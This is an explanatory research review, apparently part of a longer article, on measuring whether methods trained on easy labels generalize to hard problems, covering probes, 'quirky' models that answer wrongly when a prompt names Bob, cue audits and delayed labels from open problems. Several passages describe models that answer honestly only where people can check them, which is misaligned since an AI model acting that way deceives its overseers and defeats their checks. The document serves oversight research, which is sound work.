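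The other danger is that the model itself treats hard problems differently. A model might answer honestly where people can check it and give convincing but wrong answers elsewhere. Labels on easy problems would never correct this, because the model would already answer those honestly.

Some evidence suggests that a model's internal representation of a problem's difficulty affects its output. Lugoloobi and Russell added their probe's difficulty direction to the activations of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B while it solved MATH-500 problems. Pushing the model toward "easy" made its solutions shorter and more accurate, while pushing it toward "hard" mostly lowered its accuracy on medium and hard problems. In *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models*, Lee, Yin and colleagues (2025) instead adjusted a few attention heads, the components that pass information between words. When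 they made fairly easy problems register as harder, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote up to 15% less.

The second result is less certain. In a later check with separate data, Lee and colleagues tried to make hard problems register as easy. In the Qwen model, changing randomly chosen heads lowered the difficulty reading more than changing the selected ones did. Both experiments also concern the length and accuracy of answers rather than honesty.

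#### Alice, Bob and the quirky models

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built models that switch between honest and dishonest behavior on a known cue. They fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 sets of true-or-false or two-choice questions, making 96 models. Each model learns to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and to make a systematic error when it contains Bob. In the addition set, for example, the model learns to accept a sum for Bob only if its first digit is one too high, so for 23 + 45 it accepts 68 for Alice and 78 for Bob.

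Mallen and colleagues then checked whether a probe could recover the truth from the model's activations when the model's answer was wrong. They trained probes on Alice's easy questions, the easiest quarter of each dataset, and tested them on Bob's hard questions, the hardest quarter. The probes therefore had to generalize from easy questions to hard ones and from a trustworthy context to an untrustworthy one at the same time.

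The best type of probe, trained on easy questions, had an average AUROC of 0.79 on Bob's hard questions. A probe trained on Bob's own wrong labels scored 0.53 against the truth, and one trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts scored 0.87 on her hard questions. The easy-trained probe recovered 75% of the gap between those two scores. When probes were trained and tested on all difficulties, the best one recovered 89%. This measure differs from the SGR because its floor is a probe that learned Bob's errors, while the SGR's floor is a model without labels.

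Results varied widely around the average. The same type of probe recovered 92% on questions about which hemisphere a city is in, but only 49% on subtraction. The choice of layer also mattered, since probes on later layers sometimes followed Bob's answers. Mallen and colleagues chose layers by a rule that uses only the training context, but they proposed it after seeing that middle layers generalized better, so the 75% figure may be slightly too high.

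They also built a detector that needs no examples of bad behavior. It learns what the activations look like on Alice's easy questions and flags anything unusual. The best version distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an average AUROC of 0.95. Because both groups were hard, difficulty alone can't explain the result.

This is encouraging evidence that a model can keep track of the truth while giving a wrong answer, and that easy labels can help to find it. But the experiment is easier than a labeling gap in two ways. The models had learned from correct answers to hard questions in Alice's prompts, so they already had the knowledge. The errors were also triggered by a name, which varied independently of difficulty. In the case people worry about, difficulty would trigger the errors, and would do so on every hard question. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge that a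 model could rely on a process that departs from the truth only where nobody can supervise it, and leave that case to future work. One way to create it would be to train a model to make Bob's errors on the hard tier only, with no names in the prompts.

### Why the cues can't simply be banned

Only some cues should be removed. A ten-option format or a dataset's peculiar punctuation has nothing to do with what makes a problem hard, so the tiers should share one format. Technical vocabulary, dense notation and advanced topics should stay, because real hard problems have them too, including the open research questions that people use models on. A test without them would measure performance on hard problems that look easy, which are not the problems that people lack labels for.

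Removing a cue from the activations is harder still. Mallen and colleagues used a technique called LEACE to erase all linear information about which answer had been added to a prompt, and an experimenter could try to erase a problem's tier the same way. A linear probe could then no longer detect the tier, but a more complex classifier might. When Lugoloobi and colleagues predicted whether GPT-OSS-20B would succeed at its highest reasoning setting, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.64 and a small neural network had one of 0.76. The model may also need its estimate of difficulty to determine how long to reason.

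The hidden tier may also lack the most important cue, that nobody knows the answer. A level 5 MATH problem reads like a contest question, and contest questions have answer keys. A model that misbehaves only on questions it classifies as uncheckable will therefore behave well throughout MATH and pass the test, however carefully the experimenter matches the tiers. Models could probably recognize at least some uncheckable questions. Seo and colleagues discuss a dataset of "unanswerable" questions, such as "Do you like to go to the mountains?", and point out that ordinary reading comprehension is enough to identify them.

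### Auditing a test for cues

Since some cues have to stay, the experimenter needs to know which ones are present and whether the method depends on them. A cue that a classifier can detect is a possible leak, but demonstrating a leak requires showing that the method loses accuracy when the cue is held fixed, or that its scores change when the cue changes and the correct answer doesn't.

By this standard, Bulut showed that the four-token probe depended on the problem's identity. The 0.88 correlation on AMC problems indicates only a possible leak, because a method trained on easy problems may not use the difficulty information that a probe can read from a model's activations. Civelli and colleagues give the same warning about their own probes.

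#### Predicting the tier from the surface

The easiest test is to train a simple classifier to tell easy problems from hard ones by their surface features, then score it on problems it hasn't seen. Bulut's list of features is a good start: the topic, the number of characters and words, and the number of numerals, operators and equations. Word frequencies, the source dataset, the answer format and the number of options should be added. Training the classifier on each feature alone shows which ones to fix.

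The same features can also predict whether the model's answer is correct, so they provide a baseline for any method meant to judge answers. Bulut's baseline, which also used the human difficulty level and the model's identity, had an AUROC of 0.83. Adding 15 measurements of the model's early reasoning raised it to 0.85, with a 95% interval for the difference of −0.05 to +0.17. The measurements may have added nothing, but the interval is too wide to rule out a moderate benefit.

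If the classifier can't identify the tier, the cues on the list are weak, but Seo and colleagues warn that some shortcuts probably stay undiscovered however long the list is. The AMC results also show that activations can reveal more than words do, so the experimenter should train a second classifier on the activations, ideally both before and after the easy training, because Lugoloobi and Russell found that a problem's difficulty for humans became easier to read from one model's activations during reinforcement learning.

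#### Hiding the question

An answer-only baseline looks for cues to the answer itself. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to pick the correct option without seeing the question. It should have done no better than chance:

| Dataset | Options only | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 39% | 25% |
| MMLU-Pro | 41% | 10% |
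| SuperGPQA | 34% | 10% |
| TruthfulQA, second version | 83% | 50% |

Training made a large difference. When Chandak and colleagues prompted the same model without fine-tuning, it scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. Labels can evidently teach a model what wrong options tend to look like. If the same people or programs wrote the options for both tiers, easy labels could raise the hard-tier score without teaching the model anything about the subject. To check for this, the experimenter can train a copy of the model on the easy tier with the questions removed, then score it on the hard tier's options alone. If the task is to judge solutions, the copy sees the solution but not the problem.

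A model can score high without seeing the questions by using shortcuts or by inferring what the questions are. In an example from *BenchMarker* (2026), the options are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might choose the soda can because it is the only drink, or because it works out that the question is probably about recycling, which takes real knowledge. *BenchMarker* separates these cases by asking models to guess the missing question. If they pick the right option but guess the wrong question, it flags the item as having a shortcut.

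A flagged item is only a possible leak, since a model that sees the question may not use the shortcut. A score at chance doesn't rule out leaks either. Chandak and colleagues treat their figures as lower bounds, because a different classifier might find patterns that theirs missed. The test also doesn't check for cues in the question.

#### Scoring within tiers and within problems

An experimenter can demonstrate a leak directly by calculating the AUROC separately for each tier or, better, for each difficulty level within the hard tier. A method that scores 0.75 overall but 0.50 at every level was using difficulty to predict the labels.

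*Auditing the Judge* (2026) compared a probe with a judge model at detecting errors in MATH solutions at each difficulty level. Across three models and five levels, the share of solutions with errors ranged from 3.7% to 74.8%. The probe had the higher AUROC in all 15 combinations, and its advantage at level 5 was between 0.045 and 0.154. The study gives no margins of error for individual levels, but the probe's advantage is not confined to easy problems.

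A method can pass at every level and still use the shortcut, because level 5 contains both fairly hard and extremely hard problems. Comparing correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem rules this out, since a score that depends only on the problem gets an AUROC of exactly 0.50. The simplest design uses one correct and one incorrect solution per problem, as in Canavan and colleagues' GSM8K data, so that cues in the question alone can't raise even the pooled AUROC. The pairing relies on hidden labels, so it belongs only in the final scoring.

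Comparing answers to the same question holds difficulty fixed, but it doesn't prove that a method recognizes correct reasoning, because the answers can differ in other ways. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested a probe on 73 pairs of answers, one correct and one incorrect, to the same question. The probe scored the correct answer higher in 74% of them. In a second set of pairs, the correct answer usually stated its result later in the text. The probe was right on 76% of the pairs where the incorrect answer stated its result first and on only 52% of the others, so it may have been responding to when the result appeared.

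#### Matching easy and hard problems

The experimenter can also pair problems from the two tiers that look alike, such as a level 2 and a level 5 geometry problem of similar length, both with a whole-number answer. Pairing problems to which the surface classifier gives the same probability of being hard matches them on all its features at once. If an easy-trained method's advantage over the floor disappears on the matched hard problems, the method probably relied on those features.

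Matching controls only the features that the experimenter measured, shrinks the test set, and selects unusual problems. A level 5 problem that looks like level 2 in every respect may need a clever idea, or it may just have the wrong grade. Success on such problems doesn't show that the method would work on typical hard ones, so the experimenter should report the score on the full hard tier beside the matched score.

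#### Swapping the format

Testing the same problems in a different format shows whether a result depends on the format. Chandak and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B on level 5 MATH problems, once as multiple choice and once with free answers. Its accuracy was much higher on multiple choice. The two formats' verdicts on whether the model was correct agreed at only 0.26, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In 85% of the errors in the multiple-choice verdicts, the model was marked correct on a problem it got wrong with a free answer.

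For a hidden tier, the floor, the easy-trained score and the ceiling all need measuring with both multiple-choice and free answers. If easy labels help with multiple choice but not with free answers, the method has learned something about choosing between options. The trivial prompts that Hase and colleagues used can help show how much of a gain comes from format alone. Free answers outside mathematics are harder to score, but Chandak and colleagues found that a recent language model given the reference answer can check them about as reliably as a person. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) instead keeps scoring exact by combining the options of several questions into one list and having the model assign an option to each question.

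A gain that remains after the format swap doesn't depend on that particular format, but the vocabulary, topic and notation are unchanged, so the model can still recognize a hard problem. The format of some questions can't be swapped because they make no sense without their answer options.

#### Mixing datasets

The last test mixes items from both tiers, or from two datasets, and includes correct and incorrect answers from each. The experimenter then checks whether the method's scores separate correct answers from incorrect ones or one source from the other.

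This can reveal a failure that scoring within tiers misses. Suppose a method gives these average scores, with little variation around them:

| | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tier | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Hard tier | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Within each tier, the method ranks nearly every correct solution above every incorrect one. But a cutoff of 0.5 accepts every solution to the easy problems and rejects every solution to the hard ones, whether or not they are correct. A cutoff chosen on the easy tier, such as 0.8, also rejects every solution to the hard problems. Without hard labels, nobody would know that the hard tier needs a cutoff of 0.3.

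Canavan and colleagues ran a demanding version of this test by mixing GSM8K solutions with political claims about what ought to happen, which have no agreed truth value. A good method would score correct solutions high, incorrect ones low and the political claims in between, but some methods separated the examples largely by the dataset they came from.

Training on mixed data can also make a method perform worse. Mallen and colleagues trained an unsupervised probe, contrast-consistent search, on Alice's easy questions and recovered 54% of the gap on Bob's hard ones. When they trained it on examples from both names and all difficulties, it recovered only 15%, even though the training data now included the kind of question it was tested on.

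A method that passes has ignored the differences between those two sources, but it may still pick up on differences between another pair. Political claims are also uncheckable for a different reason than unsolved mathematics problems, which have right answers that nobody has found. A method that gives intermediate scores to political claims might still give a confident but wrong verdict on an unsolved problem.

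## How closely a hidden tier resembles problems nobody can label

A problem can enter a hidden tier only after somebody has answered it. MATH consists of competition problems with published solutions, and GPQA Diamond consists of questions that both expert checkers got right. Suppose experts try 1,000 hard questions and answer 600 of them. Those 600 can become a dataset, but the labeling gap consists of the 400 they couldn't answer. A method that solves 80% of the 600 could have almost any accuracy on the 400, because what made those questions too hard for the experts may also make them too hard for the method.

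Hiding the labels and scoring carefully can't remove this selection effect, because the final score requires known answers. An experimenter can still work out how problems with known answers differ from those without, and whether each difference makes the test too easy or too hard.

### What settled problems have in common

An unsettled problem may be badly posed, unlike a settled one, which has a definite answer. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a list of Paul Erdős's problems, and Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that Erdős stated some of them so unclearly that Bloom had to work out the most sensible version. Exam writers clarify questions before adding them to a dataset, so a method tested on a hidden tier rarely has to recognize that a question makes no sense.

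Experts also agree on the answers to settled problems, partly because dataset makers tend to discard questions that experts dispute. When specialists disagree, answering the question often requires weighing conflicting evidence, and a contest problem involves very little of that.

Even when a contest problem is new, the model's pretraining data usually contains the techniques needed to solve it, but an unsolved problem may need a method that nobody has written down.

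Correctness also stands out more in the usual datasets than it would elsewhere. Two solutions to the same word problem differ mainly in whether they are right, so a method that looks for the most obvious difference will probably find correctness. Two research proposals also differ in style, in how fashionable their topics are, and in whose opinions they support, and any of these could be more obvious than quality.

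Some differences instead make the test too harsh. Hase and colleagues trained their probes on only 160 easy labels, while people facing problems nobody can label could use as many easy labels as they could get. They could also check the model's answers to those problems in other ways, such as testing a prediction that follows from an answer.

An unsolved problem is not always hard, since a problem can stay open because few people have tried it. Quanta Magazine reports that 111 problems on Bloom's list went from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, including some that mathematicians had solved years earlier.

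| How the hidden tier differs from a real gap | Likely bias | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Every question has a definite answer | Too optimistic | The method never has to recognize a question without one |
| Experts agree on the answers | Too optimistic | Questions with conflicting evidence are missing |
| Pretraining data explain the techniques | Too optimistic | The model can apply methods it has already met |
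| Correctness is the most prominent feature | Too optimistic | A method can find it with little guidance |
| Half of the candidate answers are correct | Usually too optimistic | Some methods rely on the balance |
| The answer key contains mistakes | Too pessimistic | Correct solutions count as wrong |
| The easy tier is small | Too pessimistic | More easy labels might work better |
| Easy labels are the only supervision | Too pessimistic | People could add other checks |
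| Dataset makers kept questions that models failed | Too pessimistic | Some problems that people can't label are easy for models |
| The tested model is weaker than future ones | Unclear | A stronger model knows more but may also make more convincing mistakes |

Nobody can add up these biases, because measuring most of them would require the missing answers. But an experimenter can introduce realistic flaws into a clean dataset and measure how much the score drops.

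### Making clean datasets messier

Canavan and colleagues did this for three of the optimistic biases, studying features more prominent than truth, lopsided mixes of correct and incorrect examples, and questions with no answer.

The model, Llama 3.1, had to judge claims true or false without writing out any reasoning. Most of the mathematics and text experiments used the 8-billion-parameter version, and the unanswerable questions used the 70-billion-parameter version. Some of the methods were prompts, such as *bootstrapped few-shot* prompting, in which the model labels some examples, then sees its own labels as worked examples while it labels more, and repeats this several times.

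The other methods were probes. The easy-trained probe learned from labeled comparisons of two numbers. Contrast-consistent search looks for a direction in the activations that gives a claim and its negation confident, opposite scores. Principal component analysis (PCA) uses the direction along which the differences between claims and their negations vary most. Canavan and colleagues hoped to improve on these by combining unsupervised training with easy labels, or pooling 128 or 256 probes into an ensemble. Probes and prompts with true labels for the hard data served as upper benchmarks.

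#### Features more prominent than truth

In one version of GSM8K, the model saw two solutions to a word problem and had to say which was right. Canavan and colleagues added a remark that a professor believed one of the two answers, chosen at random. The remark was right half the time, so it carried no information, but it still lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points.

Weaker cues reduced accuracy less. Adding extra exclamation points and question marks to one of the solutions changed most methods' accuracy by less than 5 points, and rewriting a solution in the past or future tense changed it by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion is more prominent inside the model than punctuation or tense, so methods are more likely to find it instead of the truth. This is plausible, but the evidence for each cue's prominence comes from the same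 accuracies that prominence is supposed to explain.

A real gap would probably be worse in one respect. Experts are right far more than half the time on questions that people can check, so a method that had learned to predict expert opinion would look correct throughout the easy tier and go wrong only where the experts do.

The text datasets already contained competing features. LIAR consists of statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact, with one label for factual accuracy and an unrelated one for political stance. Every method's answers followed stance when the prompt asked about stance, but when it asked about accuracy, the answers of every method except the PCA ensembles still matched stance better than accuracy. The easy-trained probe also failed this way, so correct labels on number comparisons had not steered it toward factual truth. Missing information may have been part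 of the problem, because it is much easier to tell which side a remark favors than whether its figures are right, and a small model can't look anything up.

Civil Comments, a set of comments from news sites, gave a similar result. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, the answers matched the toxicity labels about as well or better for every method without hard labels except bootstrapped prompting.

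#### Lopsided data

Canavan and colleagues also varied the share of correct GSM8K solutions in the training set from 0% to 100%. They expected extreme mixes to hurt the unsupervised probes, which use two versions of each claim, one followed by "yes" and one by "no". To remove the effect of the word itself, the method subtracts the average activation of all the "yes" versions from each "yes" version, and does the same for the "no" versions. But if every claim is wrong, then every "yes" version is false and every "no" version is true, so the subtraction should also remove the difference between true and false.

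When every solution in the hard training set was wrong, contrast-consistent search and PCA did about as well as on balanced data, or better, but they did significantly worse when every solution was right. This is mildly encouraging for problems nobody can label, since a model's attempts at very hard problems are mostly wrong. The proportion of right and wrong solutions didn't affect the easy-trained probe, because it never used the hard training set.

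#### Questions with no answer

For the last challenge, Canavan and colleagues used their mixture of GSM8K solutions and political claims, for example about gun ownership, in which a good method gives the political claims middling scores. They measured this with the *relative confidence*:

relative confidence = ½ Var(G) / [½ Var(G) + ½ Var(P) + ¼ (mean of G − mean of P)²]

G is the set of scores on mathematics, P is the set of scores on political claims, and Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. If the two sets have the same mean and the mathematics scores have three times the standard deviation of the political ones, the relative confidence is 4.5 / (4.5 + 0.5), or 90%. If the two sets are distributed identically, it is 50%.

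Some methods reached an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics, but no method without hard labels reached a relative confidence of 60%. If the mathematics and political scores had equal means, the mathematics scores would need to spread only 22% more widely than the political ones to reach 60%. The methods without hard labels were therefore about as confident on political questions, which have no answer, as on arithmetic.

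Canavan and colleagues' own summary, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), describes two failures. Some unsupervised methods learned to tell mathematics from politics, which also lowers the relative confidence by pushing the two means apart. Bootstrapped prompting treated the political claims as ordinary factual questions and marked all the liberal answers as correct.

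Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that the mixture is unrealistic and that some methods sorted examples by dataset because the two sources differ so much. A real collection of hard questions would probably blend answerable and unanswerable ones more smoothly. The result for bootstrapped prompting doesn't depend on this flaw, so it is better evidence of overconfidence than the low scores of the methods that sorted by dataset.

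No method did reliably well on all three challenges, and the combined methods and ensembles helped only in some cases. But this is a narrow test of methods trained on easy problems, because Canavan and colleagues did not try fine-tuning, and comparisons of two numbers are a very limited easy tier. Adding other simple datasets made little difference in preliminary tests on the altered GSM8K problems, but an easy tier of simpler word problems might have worked better.

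### Failures that nobody would notice

Canavan and colleagues could tell that the professor's remark lowered accuracy because they had the answers. People who used the same method on problems they couldn't label would have only the verdicts, and couldn't tell from those whether the method was following the truth or the professor's remark.

Canavan and colleagues call this *silent failure*. Their example is a method for detecting AI systems that break the law in ways people wouldn't notice. Investigators could follow up on the cases it flagged, but they would never learn of the ones it missed. They warn that people might not discover such a method is inadequate until it fails catastrophically.

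A method that scores well on clean data can still fail on other data. Someone who had tested these methods only on the unmodified GSM8K problems would have had no reason to expect trouble with LIAR. Canavan and colleagues therefore recommend building test datasets around the difficulties of the intended application. They caution that their own datasets may also be incomplete, since real tasks could contain problems they didn't think of. They also deliberately leave out the case of a model that tries to interfere with the method.

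### What the test is still good for

Hidden tiers still have practical advantages that more realistic tests lack. A short program can grade thousands of MATH answers, so researchers can repeat an experiment with a different model, seed or split, and a second team can check the result.

The test can also provide evidence against a method. If easy labels don't help on problems with clear answers, standard techniques and no distractions, they are unlikely to help on messier ones. This argument holds only if the hidden tier is easier for the method than the problems nobody can label, and the pessimistic biases can make it harder. Before abandoning a failed method, an experimenter should check the answer key and try a larger easy tier.

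Some researchers draw stronger conclusions. Hase and colleagues argue that easy-to-hard generalization shows what to expect when a model moves from settings people can supervise properly to ones they can't. Because training on easy labels closed most of the gap in their experiments, they suggest that scalable oversight "may be easier than previously thought". Sun and colleagues likewise present reward models trained on easy problems as a way to align models where people can't supervise them.

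But Hase and colleagues could test only on data that people had labeled reliably, and they caution that their results may not extend to questions for which almost no amount of human effort produces accurate labels, such as unsolved scientific ones. Their optimism therefore applies best where more money or expertise could produce the labels, as in college physics, where a professor can label questions that a high school teacher can't.

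Mathematics offers a rough precedent for moving from problems with known answers to open ones. In July 2025, AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) recalls that this didn't guarantee progress in research, because Olympiad problems are puzzles with known answers. AI solved open problems within about a year anyway, so the Olympiad success was an early sign. However, this only weakly supports methods trained on easy problems. The later models were new ones with much more training, and a computer can check a formal proof without knowing the answer in advance, which makes answers to open problems easier to label in mathematics than in most fields.

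### A task that experts judge imperfectly

Research planning is closer to the tasks that worry Bowkis and colleagues. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals is better. No answer key exists, so the paper treated experienced researchers' judgments as correct.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions, such as how to anticipate attacks that nobody has designed a test for. Ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, with four assigned to each question. They worked alone first, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Based on the schedule Baig and colleagues give, this took about 90 hours of researchers' time, or roughly an hour for each comparison in the finished test.

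The first round of scores was nearly useless as an answer key, because other researchers agreed with a preference only 53% of the time, and chance would give 50%. Agreement rose to 68% for revised preferences that the researcher held with strong confidence. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points and limited how often any proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs, with an estimated agreement of 77%.

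The selection effect occurs here too. Baig and colleagues needed pairs with a fairly clear winner, so they removed most of the close calls, which are the comparisons people would most like help with.

The labels that remain are still much less certain than those in MATH. Suppose each pair has a truly better proposal, and that the label and a second researcher are each right with probability g, with independent errors. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

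g² + (1 − g)² = 0.77

This gives g ≈ 0.87, so a perfect judge would score only about 87% on the test. If the researchers share a mistaken belief, their agreement overstates their accuracy, and a model's correct answers would be marked wrong. A hidden tier with reliable answers avoids this problem only by leaving out such questions.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with 60% of the labels. With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 points, so it was barely above chance, and no other model was clearly above chance. One cause resembles the prominent features in Canavan and colleagues' experiments, except that nobody planted it. The instructions for both researchers and models were not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, but the models did so anyway when both proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues report that Fable 5 reached 69%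 on the 74 pairs that came from different questions. Given its overall score, this implies it got only about four of the other 18 right. When Baig and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, models improved by 17 points on those 18 pairs, though the sample is tiny.

Labeled examples didn't reliably help either. When Baig and colleagues put past preferences in the prompt, the models' explanations often relied on shortcuts, such as which techniques a particular researcher tended to like. The models were learning about the people who wrote the labels. Any method trained on easy problems runs this risk when the labels for those problems are opinions.

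Models do much better on a test of research judgment with measurable outcomes. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) had models plan experiments on eight machine learning tasks while a separate program wrote the code, then measured the results. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best human attempts with 2.3 times less computing for experiments (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). The kind of label can't explain the whole contrast between the two tests, because they use different models and different skills, and a model in TasteVal can learn from each experiment before planning the next. But anyone who studied only the parts of research with measurable outcomes would think far more highly of the models' judgment.

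### Scoring the method after the answers arrive

To avoid choosing only questions that experts have already settled, the experimenter can run the method on open problems, store its answers, and score them when somebody solves the problems. The solutions serve as *delayed labels*, which can't have leaked into the method because they didn't exist when it ran.

To run the experiment on an easy-trained judge, the experimenter might list 200 open conjectures and search the literature to confirm that they are open, which the Erdős list shows is necessary. The judge then gives each conjecture a probability of being true. The experimenter publishes the probabilities, or a digital fingerprint of the file, and keeps a copy of the model so that nobody can later train it on the solutions. As proofs and counterexamples appear, a separate scorer compares them with the stored probabilities.

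Until recently this would have meant a long wait for answers, but in 2026 they started to arrive quickly. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, or people with heavy help from them, solved dozens of open mathematics problems within a few months, including the Riemann hypothesis in November. Fortune (2026) reports that an AI model resolved another problem, open since 1939, on a Sunday afternoon in July, and that mathematicians had verified the result by the next morning.

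On October 6, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. Answers like these need checking before they can serve as labels. *Mathslopapocalypse* (Grossman, 2026) reports that OpenAI retracted three of the papers and revised 14 more within a day. *翻完OpenAI的722篇数学手稿，我们挑出了最重的30道名题* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that about 60% of the 372 groups of results, or more than 200, came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Experimenters would do better to use these first and the rest only after mathematicians have read them.

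The same outlet's rough search found disproofs or counterexamples in only about 50 of the 372 groups. A judge that declared every conjecture true might therefore score very well, so the experimenter should report that strategy's score as a baseline.

#### Benchmarks of unsolved questions

Epoch AI's benchmark FrontierMath: Open Problems consists of unsolved problems, each with a program that can check a proposed solution. One problem is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a 668 × 668 grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. Nobody has found such a matrix, but a computer could confirm one almost instantly.

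The checking program solves the experimenter's problem because the chosen questions have almost no labeling gap: people can't find the answer, but they could easily recognize it. The program can confirm a correct matrix, but if no such matrix exists, it will reject every attempt without showing that none exists.

Left to Solve, a website where people send AI agents to work on open problems, lists 57,410 problems and uses a proof checker to decide what counts as a solution. The checker can verify a proof that something is impossible as well as a proof that it exists, but it needs a precise formal statement of the problem. The site has formal statements for 1,939 of its problems so far, or about 3%.

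#### Which problems get settled

Delayed labels weaken the selection effect but don't remove it, because the experimenter can score only the problems that somebody solves. Suppose a judge gives verdicts on 100 conjectures, mathematicians settle 30 within a year, and the judge is right about 27 of those. Its accuracy is 90% on the settled conjectures but could be anywhere from 27% to 97% on all 100, depending on the 70 that remain open. The experimenter should publish the number still open next to the score and update both as more answers arrive.

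The problems solved first are probably the easier ones, or those closest to existing methods. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes finding one of his favorite techniques, which he had used in published work, in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems. Sauer calls the solutions deeply creative, but the technique already existed. Problems that need an entirely new technique may stay open much longer.

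When AI systems solve the problems, the sample also leans toward problems that AI can solve. A judge built on a similar model will probably do better on these than on problems that no model has solved. The labels are sound, since a machine-checked proof is correct whoever found it, but they come from the part of mathematics where the judge is likely to be strongest. Comparing the judge's accuracy on problems that people solved and problems that AI solved would give some idea of how much this matters.

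Outside mathematics, a label that arrives later may not show whether an answer is right. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave models research literature that stopped at 2025, had them propose new work, and compared more than 90,000 proposals with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The models fell well short of the researchers in both the literature they cited and the ideas they proposed. But this kind of score measures how well a model predicts what researchers will do, so it would penalize an excellent idea that nobody pursued in 2026 and reward a mistaken one that was popular.

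Running the proposed experiments would give a better label in some cases. Baig and colleagues analyzed the discussions between their researchers and traced 23% of the disagreements to different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalize. An experiment could eventually settle those disagreements. Another 21% arose because the researchers weighted importance, novelty and the chance of success differently, and no later result would show who was right.
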